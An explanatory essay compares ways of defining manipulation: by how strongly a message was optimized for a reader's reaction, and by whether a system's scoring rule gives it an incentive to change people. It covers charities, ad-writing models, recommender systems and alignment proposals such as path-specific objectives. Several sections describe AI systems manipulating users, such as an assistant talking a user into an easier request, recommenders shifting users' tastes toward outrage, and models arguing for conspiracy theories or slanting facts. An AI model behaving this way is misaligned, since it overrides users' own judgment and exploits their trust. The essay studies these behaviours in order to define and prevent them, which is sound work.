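# Defining manipulation by how hard a message was optimized for a person's response

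## What manipulation and optimization mean here

Manipulation is a way of influencing what people believe, want, feel or do. Philosophers usually distinguish it from rational persuasion, which works by giving people reasons and evidence, and from coercion, which works by force or threats. They agree on little else, and they dispute what the many things people call manipulation have in common. Until recently, few of them studied everyday manipulation in its own right. They mostly discussed manipulation when writing about consent, because a patient whom a doctor has manipulated into an operation has arguably not consented to it.

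Some of the newer interest in manipulation comes from AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. One proposal in that field defines manipulation in terms of optimization. Under this definition, a message is manipulative if a person or program selected it for the reaction it would produce, regardless of its content.

### Between rational persuasion and coercion

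The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) starts with an imaginary case in which Tonya plans to do one thing and Irving wants her to do another. Irving has given her his reasons without success, and he is unwilling to use force. The entry lists ten tactics he might try next. For example, he could exaggerate the advantages of what he wants and play down its drawbacks, make her feel guilty about her own preference, or nag her. He could also let her know that he will sulk or stop being her friend if she goes her own way, which most people would call emotional blackmail. Readers may disagree about particular cases. If Tonya's plan is seriously immoral, for instance, making her feel guilty about it is perhaps not manipulative.

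Manipulation is easier to distinguish from coercion. Kiener, in *Coercion*, an article for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. People also use the word more loosely, for peer pressure or the effects of advertising, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* uses a narrower sense that excludes mere disapproval, emotional manipulation and wheedling. Even so, Irving's sulk is a threat of a kind. Some philosophers deal with this by placing influence on a scale of increasing pressure, from rational persuasion, which involves none, through manipulation to coercion. An early example, from the medical ethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, is a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best course and could say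 no, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor.

The line fits nagging and sulking well, but it fits exaggeration badly because a man who oversells his plan puts no pressure on anyone. "Between" is therefore only a rough guide to where manipulation lies. Some things in the gap also aren't manipulation. Someone who dresses up for a job interview is trying to make an impression for which one day's clothes are almost no evidence, and few people would call that manipulation. The philosophical definitions are meant to specify exactly which part of the gap is manipulative.

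"Persuasion" is a broader term than "rational persuasion". *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses "persuasion" for any influence directed at changing a person's beliefs or behavior, and treats manipulation as one harmful kind of it. Researchers who measure an AI system's persuasiveness generally use the term in this broad sense. They measure how much people's beliefs or behavior changed, and they cannot tell from a large change whether good or bad reasons caused it.

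### Which influences manipulate, and when that is wrong

The question of which influences are manipulative, and how to tell, is easy to confuse with the question of when and why manipulation is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the first the identification question and the second the evaluation question.

A change to the story shows why these questions need separate answers. Suppose Tonya is a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving is an FBI interrogator who plays on her guilt until she reveals where it is. Irving has manipulated her in any ordinary sense of the word, but hardly anyone would say he should have let the bomb go off. Some philosophers conclude that manipulation always counts against an act but can be outweighed, so Irving should still have preferred a method that wasn't manipulative if he had one. Others hold that manipulation is only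 presumed to be wrong, and that in some settings the presumption lapses and leaves nothing to regret, as when a player misdirects an opponent in a game. Shlomo Cohen, in a 2025 book, denies that manipulation is even typically bad, because so much of it smooths over awkwardness between people.

For reasons like these, most philosophers don't include wrongness in the definition of manipulation, whereas "murder" already means a wrongful killing. Still, what manipulation is and whether it is wrong constrain each other. If manipulation is every influence besides rational persuasion and coercion, and manipulation is always wrong, then people may never influence each other except by argument. The encyclopedia entry calls this conclusion radical, and few would accept it.

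The accounts compared below mainly address how to identify manipulation, so someone who uses one to classify many letters, speeches and advertisements as manipulative has not yet judged any of them to be wrong.

### A charity with 100 drafts

Optimization means choosing among alternatives by how well they score on some target. An engineer who compares several bridge designs, all strong enough, and builds the lightest is optimizing for weight. A piece of writing can be optimized in the same way.

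Suppose a charity writes 100 drafts of a letter asking for money, predicts the donations each would bring in, and sends the draft with the highest prediction. The drafts are the alternatives and the predicted donations are the score. Computer scientists call this best-of-n selection, where n is the number of drafts. The response is whatever the sender wants to change in the reader, whether a belief, a desire, a feeling or an action. Here it is an action, giving money.

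The score in this example measures only how much money a letter would raise. The winning letter may be the one that explains most clearly what a donation pays for, the one with the most harrowing photograph, or one with a deadline that the charity made up. A charity that scored its drafts by factual accuracy could run the same procedure on the same 100 drafts and post a different letter. So it is not enough to know that somebody optimized a message without also knowing what they optimized it for.

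It also matters how selective the choice was. Taking the better of two drafts narrows the alternatives a little, and taking the best of 100 narrows them a lot. Writing 100 drafts and posting one at random does not narrow them at all, however much work went into the writing. Optimization pressure is how strongly the choice narrowed the alternatives, and information theory offers ways to measure it in bits. Describing what the choice changed also requires a baseline, meaning what would have happened without it. For the charity, a natural baseline is one of its drafts picked at random.

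Optimization pressure is separate from the social pressure that Irving applies when he nags. A teenager who asks his parents for a new phone every evening in the same words puts a lot of social pressure on them, but his request is barely optimized. If a charity sends one courteous letter chosen from 100, it applies little social pressure, but the letter is heavily optimized.

### Where the choosing happens

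In the simplest case, a person writes variants, tries them out and keeps what works. Wikipedia raises money this way, running hundreds of tests a year in which different donation banners appear live on its pages for about an hour at a time, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Wikimedia Lets Donor Research Guide Its Online Fundraising*. The staff change one thing at a time, such as wording, pictures or suggested amounts. In a 2009 test of text-only banners, the one that linked to a personal letter from the site's founder, Jimmy Wales, did 20 times better than the next best message, and the foundation adopted it. Wikipedia scores its banners by measuring people's responses, whereas the imaginary charity had only a forecast of them.

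Small differences in what an appeal emphasizes can affect how people respond, and such tests can select for them. *Do Appeals to Donor Benefits Raise More Money* reports a field experiment with 540,000 Alaskans through a state giving program. People who received an appeal to the warm feeling that comes from giving were 4.5 percent more likely to give than people in the control group, and gave 20 percent more. An appeal to the good the money would do for its recipients had no effect on average donations. The experiment was research, but a fundraiser who switches to the first appeal because of the result is choosing a message by how donors reacted to it. The appeal need not be false, since giving may well feel good.

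A program can also choose what to say during a conversation. *UP-NRPA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for dialogues with a goal, tested on tasks that include persuading somebody to donate to charity. The planner has a fixed menu of strategies, each with plain-language instructions for a language model, an AI system that writes text. Before each move, the planner simulates whole conversations. A language model writes both the planner's side and the replies of an imagined listener, who has a personality profile and a decision-making style. The program scores each conversation by whether it reached the goal and how many turns it took. When a conversation beats the best score so far, the program shifts its choices toward the moves in that conversation and tries again.

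In its strongest setup, the planner got a donation from every simulated listener, in a little over four turns on average, while a model with a standard prompt got one from 47 percent. Because the listeners were simulated, these results are weak evidence about real donors. The example matters for the vocabulary because the discarded drafts are now whole imagined conversations, which the listener never sees, and the language model needed no extra training to produce them.

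Training is the last place where optimization can happen, and the least visible. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that its outputs earn a higher reward, which is a number that scores each output. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the usual method for language models. People compare pairs of answers and say which is better, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Its predictions then serve as the reward, so people don't have to judge every answer. This reward represents people's judgment of an answer, but a reward can equally represent what people do after reading it.

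*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a language model to write ad text that gets more clicks. Meta took old ads that advertisers had run in several versions, with the same picture and audience but different text, and compared the versions in pairs. In each pair, it marked the text with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) as the preferred one. It trained a reward model on these pairs to score ad text, then used reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to write text that scored well. Training also penalized text that was too long or strayed too far from the model's original way of writing. In a ten-week trial in early 2024 with nearly 35,000 American advertisers, those who had the new model got a 6.7 percent higher click-through rate than those who had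 an earlier one, which Meta had trained only to imitate a set of chosen ads. The earlier model is a baseline in the sense above, though not a pure one, because some of its examples came from instructions such as "make actionable" and "empathize".

A model trained like this can write a single ad, without drafting alternatives, and past readers' clicks will still have influenced it. Somebody could ask to see the charity's 99 rejected letters, but this ad has no rejected versions to inspect, because the selection happened earlier, during training, and its result is now part of the model.

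In practice, a single message can be optimized in several of these places. Meta's tool suggests texts from the trained model, the advertiser picks up to five versions, possibly after editing them, and Meta's delivery system then favors the versions that perform best. Writers can also select in their heads, which leaves no record. One of the two experiments in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) paid ordinary Americans extra for writing the charity posts that would bring in the most money, and presumably those writers dropped some sentences because they doubted that readers would give. Posts by GPT-4.5, a language model, still drew more donations than posts by people.

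Persuasive success also doesn't prove that a particular message was heavily optimized. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found AI more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. That result alone does not show that any program compared drafts to find what would make a given donor pay. In their experiments on political opinions, though, the researchers told the AI to persuade by supplying information, because earlier work had identified that as the best strategy. They had therefore chosen a general method for its effect before the conversations began.

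### What to look at

A donor who wants to know whether the charity's winning letter manipulated her could check it for false claims or a heavy-handed appeal to guilt. She could think back over how she came to give, and ask whether she weighed reasons or merely reacted. Or she could ask the charity how it chose that letter.

Counting manipulative cues in a message and measuring its effect on people can give different answers. Akbulut and colleagues studied 10,101 participants in three countries. Most talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro about public policy, finance or health, while a comparison group read information cards. The researchers counted manipulative cues in what the model wrote and separately measured whether people's beliefs and behavior changed. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict how often people changed. Neither measurement captures how a message was chosen.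 Two charities could send identical letters even if one wrote its letter in an afternoon and the other selected its letter from 100 candidates.

That history can matter even though every letter has to be worded somehow and any wording affects the reader. Defenders of nudges, which are small deliberate changes in how a choice is presented, argue that such influence is often unavoidable. A surgeon has to describe an operation by either its 90 percent survival rate or its 10 percent fatality rate, and patients are more likely to agree when they hear the survival rate, so these defenders see no reason to object if the surgeon chooses the wording on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a crowded subway car. He can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't excuse him for deliberately bumping a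 rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

The subway case shows that an influence nobody could have avoided may still be objectionable when somebody aims it. It does not show that aiming makes an influence manipulative, since the rival can object to much besides Jones's intentions, and a charity that aims a letter at its readers may leave them better informed. This leaves open whether the test for manipulation should be the message itself, the listener's reasoning, or the process that chose the message.

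## The claim that manipulation is optimizing a message for the reaction it gets

The optimization account judges a message by how it was chosen. The more strongly someone selected the message for the response it would produce, the more manipulative it is. A message can therefore manipulate a reader even if it is true and she thinks it over carefully. Suppose a charity mails whichever of 100 drafts raises the most money. On this account, it manipulates its readers to some extent, even if the letter plainly describes what a donation buys. It would not have manipulated them if it had picked the same letter at random.

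The view grew out of short pieces on AI alignment websites. The three most important address different worries, and none presents the view as a finished definition.

### From optimizing the user to leaving her conclusions alone

The oldest source is *User maximization* (2016), an encyclopedia entry by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research. In it, designers tell an AI to choose whatever policy (a general way of behaving) gives the highest probability that the user's instructions are carried out. Those instructions depend partly on what the AI says to the user, so the designers have unintentionally told it to optimize her. The AI can raise the probability by getting her to ask for easier things.

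In an invented example, a user wants a novel translated. The AI has a 60 percent chance of doing this well and a 99 percent chance of writing a decent one-page summary. If it starts translating, it scores 0.60. If it first tries to talk her into wanting a summary, and this works nine times in ten, it scores 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.60, or about 0.95. The AI picks the policy p with the highest total, over all possible instructions i, of P(i | p) × P(success | i, p). The first factor is the probability that the user gives instruction i when the AI behaves according to p, so the AI can raise its score by influencing what she asks for. The designers could instead fix the instruction as whatever she asked for before the AI said anything. The AI would then be scored only on the translation, and talking her into a summary would not raise its score.

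Fixing the instruction removes only one source of manipulation. Yudkowsky's companion entry, *User manipulation*, argues more generally that if an AI's goal involves any steps that interact with people, the AI will by default have a reason to influence them. An AI that aims to improve itself, for example, does better if its programmers don't interfere. The translating AI would also do better if its user didn't interrupt.

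The same thing can happen when users give no instructions. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) gives the example of recommender systems, the programs that pick what people see next on a website. Such a system could get more reward in training by making its users more predictable, because predictable users are easier to keep engaged.

These warnings use the word "optimize" without defining it. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting points, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting a guess. If someone overwrites the guess halfway through, the program still arrives at about 1.414. The definition covers far more than computer programs. A tree also qualifies,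 because it keeps growing toward its full size after somebody cuts off a branch. Billiard balls rolling around a table do not, because a nudge to one of them changes where they all come to rest.

Flint's definition is broader than choosing among alternatives by their score, because a tree meets it without comparing alternatives. Flint contrasts it with an earlier definition by Yudkowsky, which looks at how unlikely an outcome as good as the actual one would have been if nobody had worked toward it. Yudkowsky's measure suits the charity's letter, which can't react to anything once it is mailed. A random draw from the 100 drafts would pick the most lucrative one only 1 time in 100. Flint's definition suits a conversation in which a listener tells a fundraiser that charities waste money, that she is short this month, and finally that she has to go, and the fundraiser finds a way back to the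 request each time. Two friends who happen to mention the same charity are more like the billiard balls, because a small interruption may change the subject for good.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, connected this broad notion of optimization to manipulation. Byrnes works on the safety of AI systems designed along the lines of the human brain, and wanted a principled way to tell good counsel from manipulation. One candidate test was whether the AI is optimizing toward what the person ends up deciding or wanting. Ideally, it would give her relevant information and have no preference about what she decided or wanted. Her desires might change a great deal, but the AI would not have picked the information to change them in a particular direction.

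Byrnes thinks this fits ordinary intuitions about manipulation fairly well. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and she presses it, people attribute her action to what Bob wanted and see her as his tool. But Byrnes rejects the idea because he doubts that an AI could explain anything new and difficult without caring whether the listener understood it.

### Four versions

Yudkowsky's imagined AI gains from the user's action of giving an easier instruction, while Byrnes is mainly concerned with people's desires. This is one of several differences lost when people say only that a message is manipulative because somebody optimized it. They might mean that the sender optimized it a lot, chose the wrong kind of target, put effect before truth, or would have said something else if the listener had seemed likely to react differently. Often several of these are true of the same message,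 but a message can be manipulative by one of these standards and not by another.

The amount version measures manipulation by optimization pressure, so the best of 100 letters manipulates more than the better of two. The Effective Altruism Forum post *perils of optimizing in social contexts* gives a reason to care about the amount. Suppose Alice and Bob each take 12 subjects. You learn by chance that Alice got a B+ in chemistry, and you hear Bob boasting about an A- in history. Alice may well be the better student, because Bob probably picked his best grade to boast about, in which case none of his other 11 grades is higher. The more selecting you think somebody has done, the more you should discount what they tell you.

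The amount version on its own treats all responses alike, whether the charity scored its drafts by how well readers understood its work or by how guilty they felt. Under the target version, whether a message is manipulative depends on which response the sender wanted. The forum post similarly distinguishes working out how to get someone to say yes from working out how to explain something so clearly that people aren't confused.

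Beliefs, desires and actions are hard to separate here, because people usually act on all of them at once. Max Harms, whose own proposal would penalize an AI for changing people's values, tried to separate them in a reply to Byrnes. In his view, an AI may tell him that a store is closed, which changes his plan to go there, but it should not change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. The distinction is clear enough for the store but less clear for the pigs, since a person who learns new facts about how pigs live may come to care more about them without anyone intending it.

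Under the truth version, a sender may optimize for a response as long as they choose only among true messages. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested such a constraint. Participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then discussed it with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. When the researchers told the model to argue for the theory, belief in it rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. In a separate experiment, they also told it to use only accurate arguments and to optimize for accuracy as well as persuasion, and belief rose by 4.6 points. The share of checkable claims that were plainly false fell from 22.8 to 5.9 percent.

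The constraint removed most of the effect, but this was a favorable case for it. About nine in ten of the theories were false, so the model had few true things to say for them, whereas a charity with a good cause has many. The experiment also can't show whether the remaining 4.6 points came from false claims the model still made or from true ones that gave a misleading impression.

A writer can slant a message a lot without saying anything false. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave 12 language models 160 scenarios, each with three facts in favor of a decision and three against. Every model summarized the facts for the person deciding, once neutrally and once on behalf of an institution with an objective such as raising enrollment, without being told how to pursue it. Even with an objective, the models included 98.5 percent of the unfavorable facts, against 99.6 percent without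 one. But all 12 moved favorable facts toward the front, though for one of them the shift was too small to rule out chance, and all 12 described the facts in more favorable language. Calling a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900," for example, makes it sound low without changing the number. A fact-checker would find very little to correct in such changes, but the study measured only the text, so it doesn't establish how far a reader's decision would move.

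The counterfactual version tests whether the message depended on the reaction the sender expected. The charity's letter did, because the charity would have sent a different letter if it had forecast a better response to that one. An encyclopedia editor would write that Paris is the capital of France whatever readers were likely to do with the information. The JANUS experiment comes close to testing for this dependence, since it kept the facts and the reader the same and changed the institution's objective. A stricter test would also keep the objective the same and change only the reaction the model predicted from the reader.

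A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests comparing listeners as well. An AI that wants everyone to choose a future full of pink ponies would adapt its arguments to each person so that everyone chose ponies, including people who hate horses. If it were giving honest counsel, the outcome would depend on who was listening. The manipulative AI gets the same outcome whoever is listening, which is the kind of robustness that Flint uses to recognize optimization. The commenter acknowledges that the test is imperfect, because good advice sometimes leads very different people to the same answer.

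Different versions of the claim can give very different results for the same message. A charity with only two drafts fully meets the counterfactual test because it would have sent the other draft if the forecasts had been reversed, yet it did hardly any optimizing. The test is harder to apply to Meta's ad-writing model, which learned from past readers' clicks. The model may not predict how the person now looking at an ad will react, so there may be no current prediction to vary. Its text still depends on people's reactions, because it would have learned to write differently if earlier readers had clicked on other ads. The counterfactual test therefore has to consider changes in the reactions the model was trained on.

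### Reasons to accept the account

In 1954 the American tobacco industry's research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasized research favorable to smoking and questioned the rest. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models this tactic on a computer, using a setup called a two-armed bandit. Simulated scientists choose between treatment A, which everyone knows works half the time, and treatment B, which works slightly more often, though they can learn this only from trials. Each round they try the treatment they favor, share their results, and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence.

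The model also contains policy makers, who run no experiments and start out doubtful about B. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who looks through all the scientists' results and passes on only those that happen to favor A. Even though every result is real and nobody does bad science, under many settings of the model the scientists become more than 99 percent sure that B is better while the policy makers become nearly certain that A is. The policy makers do better when they hear directly from more scientists.

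Each message in this story is hard to fault on its own. The policy makers' reasoning is mostly sound too, but they treat the propagandist's results as if nobody had picked them, and they count some results twice. A defender of the optimization account can explain exactly what went wrong, because the propagandist chose the results for their effect on belief. This is probably the best argument for the account, but people who hold the truth version can't use it, because everything the propagandist passes on is true.

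In the same study, Weatherall and colleagues found that journalists who try to be fair to both sides can affect public belief in much the same way as the propagandist. These journalists mislead their readers, but the account does not count this as manipulation if they choose results for balance and not for what readers will conclude. Anyone who thinks manipulation is bad because of its effects may find this exclusion hard to accept.

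Another attraction is that the account needs no theory of good reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulating people as changing their beliefs or behavior "without their full awareness or consent". To apply that to the charity's letter, somebody has to decide how much a reader must know about the letter to be fully aware, and whether her donation counts as consent. Philosophers who define manipulation as influence that goes around a person's reasoning have to say what counts as reasoning, and whether guilt can be part of it. The optimization account requires knowing only which drafts the charity had, how it scored them and which one it sent. An engineer can inspect a scoring rule much more easily than a reader's mind. But some versions of the account lose this advantage. The target version may require telling a changed desire from a changed plan, as Harms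 tried to do, and the truth version requires settling disputes about what the facts are.

This definition also doesn't require settling whether an AI system has intentions. We can describe how clicks shaped Meta's model without deciding whether the model is trying to do anything to its readers. Flint sets the question aside for the same reason, since a tree grows toward its full height and recovers from damage whether or not it has a purpose.

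This definition is broad enough to cover messages that hardly anyone would call manipulative. Suppose families kept singing a certain lullaby for generations because babies fell asleep to it, and forgot the ones that didn't work. The lullaby has been selected over a long time for its listeners' response, so it fits the definition. A defender can say that it manipulates harmlessly, since calling something manipulation doesn't imply that it is wrong. Or she can limit the definition to certain target responses and exclude sleep. The first reply uses "manipulation" much more broadly than people usually do, and the second requires her to say which responses count and why.

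Finally, optimization comes in degrees, and manipulation seems to as well. People describe one advertisement as slightly manipulative and another as shameless. In one of Flint's examples, a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley will still get there if somebody pushes it aside, but not if a barrier blocks it. With the help of a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom, the ball can get past the barrier too. Flint counts the ball and robot together as a stronger optimizing system than the ball alone, and sees a continuous range of cases between them. Likewise, a fundraiser who gives up at the first objection is optimizing less than one who can get past five. Anyone who defines manipulation with a sharp boundary would have to say at which objection it began.

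### A true report that leads to a worse choice

An example from an online discussion among alignment researchers shows how differently the four versions can classify the same message. The example is another two-armed bandit, this time with a single gambler. She expects the red arm to pay an average of 1 per pull and the blue arm 2, and she always pulls the arm she expects to pay more. Both estimates are too high, since red averages 1/2 and blue 2/3. But she ranks the arms correctly, so she pulls blue, the better arm.

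Now an adviser shows her a long and accurate record of past payoffs from the blue arm, and nothing about the red one. Her estimate for blue drops from 2 to about 2/3 while her estimate for red stays at 1, so she switches to red. From then on she earns an average of 1/2 per pull instead of 2/3, a loss of 1/6.

A short record is enough to make her switch. In the original example, her uncertainty about each arm's average has a variance of 1. If single payoffs also vary around their average with a variance of 1, Bayes' rule gives her initial guess the same weight as one observed pull. After n pulls that average 2/3, her estimate for blue is (2 + 2n/3) / (1 + n). This equals 1 after three pulls, the same as her estimate for red. After four pulls it is 0.93, so she switches to red. After 100 pulls it is 0.68.

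Overall, her estimates are now closer to the truth, but her choice is worse. The loss lasts only until she learns enough about the red arm, which she may do by pulling it. If she has seen 100 blue pulls and her first two red pulls each pay exactly 1/2, her estimate for red falls to 0.67, just under the 0.68 she expects from blue, and she goes back to blue. With ordinary luck, it could take much longer. Someone who chooses only once, as with an operation or a house, can't learn this way.

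Whether the adviser manipulated her depends on why he showed her that record. Suppose he earns a commission whenever she pulls the red arm. He could have shown her the blue record, the red record, both or neither, and he chose the blue record alone because only that would make her switch.

Under the amount version, he manipulated her only a little, because picking one report out of four is light optimization, even though it reversed her decision. If he had gone through thousands of blue payoffs and shown her only the lowest, he would have optimized much harder, with the same result.

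The target version can be applied only once someone has said which responses count. The adviser wanted an action and got it by changing a belief. Byrnes's wording covers what a person ends up deciding as well as what she ends up wanting, so it classes the adviser's message as manipulation. Harms's narrower view concerns only values. The person he advised wanted money before she saw the record and still wants it now, so on that view he didn't manipulate her.

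He also isn't manipulating her under the truth version, since every payoff he reported was real. To count his report as manipulation, defenders of that version would have to require that the whole report leave her with a true picture of which arm is better. That requirement is much stronger than accuracy, and much honest but incomplete advice would fail it.

His report counts most clearly as manipulation under the counterfactual version, because his choice of report depended on the reaction he expected. If she had started out expecting only 0.6 from the red arm, the blue record would have left her on blue, and he would have had no reason to show it to her. Another adviser, with no commission, might show her the same record because it is the only one he has. He would have shown it whatever he expected her to do next, so he has not manipulated her under this version, although she loses the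 same 1/6 per pull.

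## Judging the system by its incentive to change the person

The adviser who earned a commission whenever the gambler pulled the red arm stood to gain from changing her mind, while the adviser without a commission did not. Anyone who knew how the two men earned their money could have seen this before either showed her anything. Some AI researchers have turned this observation into a formal test. If changing a person would raise a system's score, they say the system has an incentive to change that person.

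This test applies to a system and its scoring rule, rather than to messages as the optimization account does. The adviser on commission has an incentive to change the gambler even on a day when he shows her both records and she stays on blue. The test also doesn't measure optimization pressure, since a system can have the incentive without having searched for the right words.

### Paths from the action to the score

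In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues state the test using causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. A decision node stands for the system's choice, and utility nodes stand for the quantities that make up its score. The remaining nodes, often called chance nodes, stand for facts that the system doesn't choose but may affect.

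One example is a program that recommends posts and tries to get as many clicks as possible. An arrow runs from the posts to the clicks, because people click on what interests them. Another runs from the posts to the user's opinions, and a third from her opinions to the clicks. So the program can get more clicks either by finding posts that suit the user as she is or by changing her into someone who clicks more, for instance by stirring up her emotions.

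Suppose the program showed the user its best choice of posts, but she ended up with the opinions that some other choice would have produced. If that would change the program's expected score, it has what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive over her opinions. Formally, a system has this incentive over a variable X if, for every policy that maximizes its expected score, E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U] for some decision d. Here U is the score, X_d is the value X would take if the system chose d, and U(X_d) is the score with X set to that value and the system's actual choice unchanged. Both expectations are conditional on what the system knows when it decides.

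Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows such an incentive over X exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to a utility node. The path shows only that the incentive is possible. If angry and calm users clicked equally often, the program would gain nothing by making anyone angry. The user's opinions from before she opened the site also affect her clicks, but no arrow leads from the posts to those opinions, so the program has no incentive to control them.

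The clicks themselves lie on a path of this kind, so the program has an incentive to affect them as well. Few people would object, since clicking is how the user picks what to read. We therefore learn little from hearing that a system has an incentive to affect a person unless we also hear which part of her it would affect.

### A calm article and an outrage article

Suppose a news site shows a reader one article now and another later, and counts her clicks. If the first article is calm, her taste doesn't change, and she clicks on each article with probability 0.5. If the first is an outrage article, she clicks on it with probability only 0.4, but it gives her a taste for outrage, and she clicks on a later outrage article with probability 0.9.

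| First article | Clicks now | Clicks later | Total | Clicks later with natural taste | Total with natural taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Outrage | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

A program that maximizes total clicks shows the outrage article first, even though the reader currently prefers the calm one. If her taste were what it would be after reading the calm article, the outrage article would earn 0.9 clicks instead of 1.3. These numbers differ, so the program has an instrumental control incentive over her taste.

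The site could try to fix this by rewarding good tastes and penalizing bad ones, but then somebody would have to write down which tastes are good. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to avoid that. The designers mark part of the person's state as "delicate", meaning that a reward for it is hard to specify and deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. Political beliefs are one of the paper's examples. The designers then compute the system's score as if its action had not changed the delicate part.

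To do this for the news site, they first pick a default action, such as showing the calm article, and predict the taste the reader would have after it. They then simulate each first article with her later taste fixed at that prediction, while its other effects play out as usual. The site shows the article that scores highest, which is now the calm one, by 1.0 to 0.9. In symbols, the score of an action a is U(a, Z_ā), where ā is the default action and Z_ā is the delicate state that would have followed it. Since Z_ā doesn't depend on a, the action can't affect the score through the reader's taste.

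Everitt and colleagues had already suggested a similar fix, in which the program is scored on the clicks a separate model predicts. The model has to predict what the user would click on as she was before the program's posts changed her. If it learned from clicks she made afterward, the program would again have an incentive to change her.

Both repairs score the program on a hypothetical reader, for example one who has read the outrage article but still has the taste she would have had after the calm one. Nobody can observe how often such a reader clicks. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments alone can't determine these scores beyond a single step. Designers also need a simulation or extra assumptions, so the method is only as reliable as their model of the reader.

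The method doesn't stop a system from benefiting when the delicate state changes for some other reason. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' tests, a simulated agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects 10. An agent with the path-specific score takes the long path. But if the person falls in anyway, even because the agent accidentally bumped into them, the agent takes the short path. By the same logic, a news site with this score would not try to make readers angry, but it would show outrageous stories to a reader who was already angry.

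### Change without an incentive

A system can also change people as a side effect. Suppose the articles that most interest a reader, given her present views, also radicalize her. A site designed only to interest her will radicalize her, although it gains nothing from her new views. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you use it as a mallet.

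Their own simulation of a recommender did not meet this condition. It had ten types of user and ten types of article, and users became more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific scoring slowed the change in users' preferences with almost no loss of accuracy. But preferences drifted somewhat even when the program recommended articles at random, and they drifted faster when it was accurate, because it kept showing users the same topics. The researchers had assumed that exposure changes taste, so the simulation isn't evidence of how much real readers would change. It does show that if exposure has this effect, removing the incentive is not enough to prevent drift.

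*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a worse side effect, using an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing poetry, but his AI assistant could motivate him to, and if he became a poet he would hate it. An assistant that scores his life by the preferences he would have had without its influence will push him into poetry and keep him there, because his misery doesn't affect the score.

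Ignoring a change can even make a system behave worse. Suppose the news site can choose between the calm article and a clickbait headline, which gets 0.7 clicks now but lowers the reader's trust, so she clicks later with probability only 0.2. Counting all clicks, clickbait gets 0.9 and the calm article gets 1.0. If the designers mark her trust as delicate and hold it at its natural value, clickbait scores 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 and the site chooses it, because the score no longer includes the effect of lost trust. Carroll and colleagues found the same problem with a different clickbait example. Farquhar and colleagues' simulation avoided it by treating only preferences as delicate and letting the program earn loyalty through good service, which is one possible solution.

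Counting only the next click doesn't solve the problem either. A site that did so would rank the calm article above outrage, by 0.5 to 0.4, but it would rank clickbait above both. YouTube looked into longer time horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues (2024) conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people. A longer horizon gives a system time to influence people slowly and benefit from it, while a shorter one leaves out the long-term harms.

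### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* discusses four things that a definition of manipulation might include: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects its objective. Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Harm usually means that she ends up worse off than she would have been otherwise. The paper doesn't combine the four into a single definition, though it regards covertness as probably necessary.

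It argues that an incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. It isn't sufficient because a system may never act on its incentive, perhaps because it had too little data or its training stopped early. Intent could distinguish systems that act on the incentive from those that don't. One proposed check is to change how a system's actions affect people and see whether it adapts to keep its influence. This resembles the counterfactual version of the optimization account, but it varies the effects of the system's actions on people, not only how people are likely to react to a message.

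The paper argues that an incentive to change the person isn't necessary for manipulation, because a network with random settings has a tiny chance of producing an extremely manipulative message. This will convince people who define manipulation by its effects, but probably not defenders of the optimization account. On that account, the random network isn't manipulating anyone, and neither is a charity that sends a randomly chosen letter.

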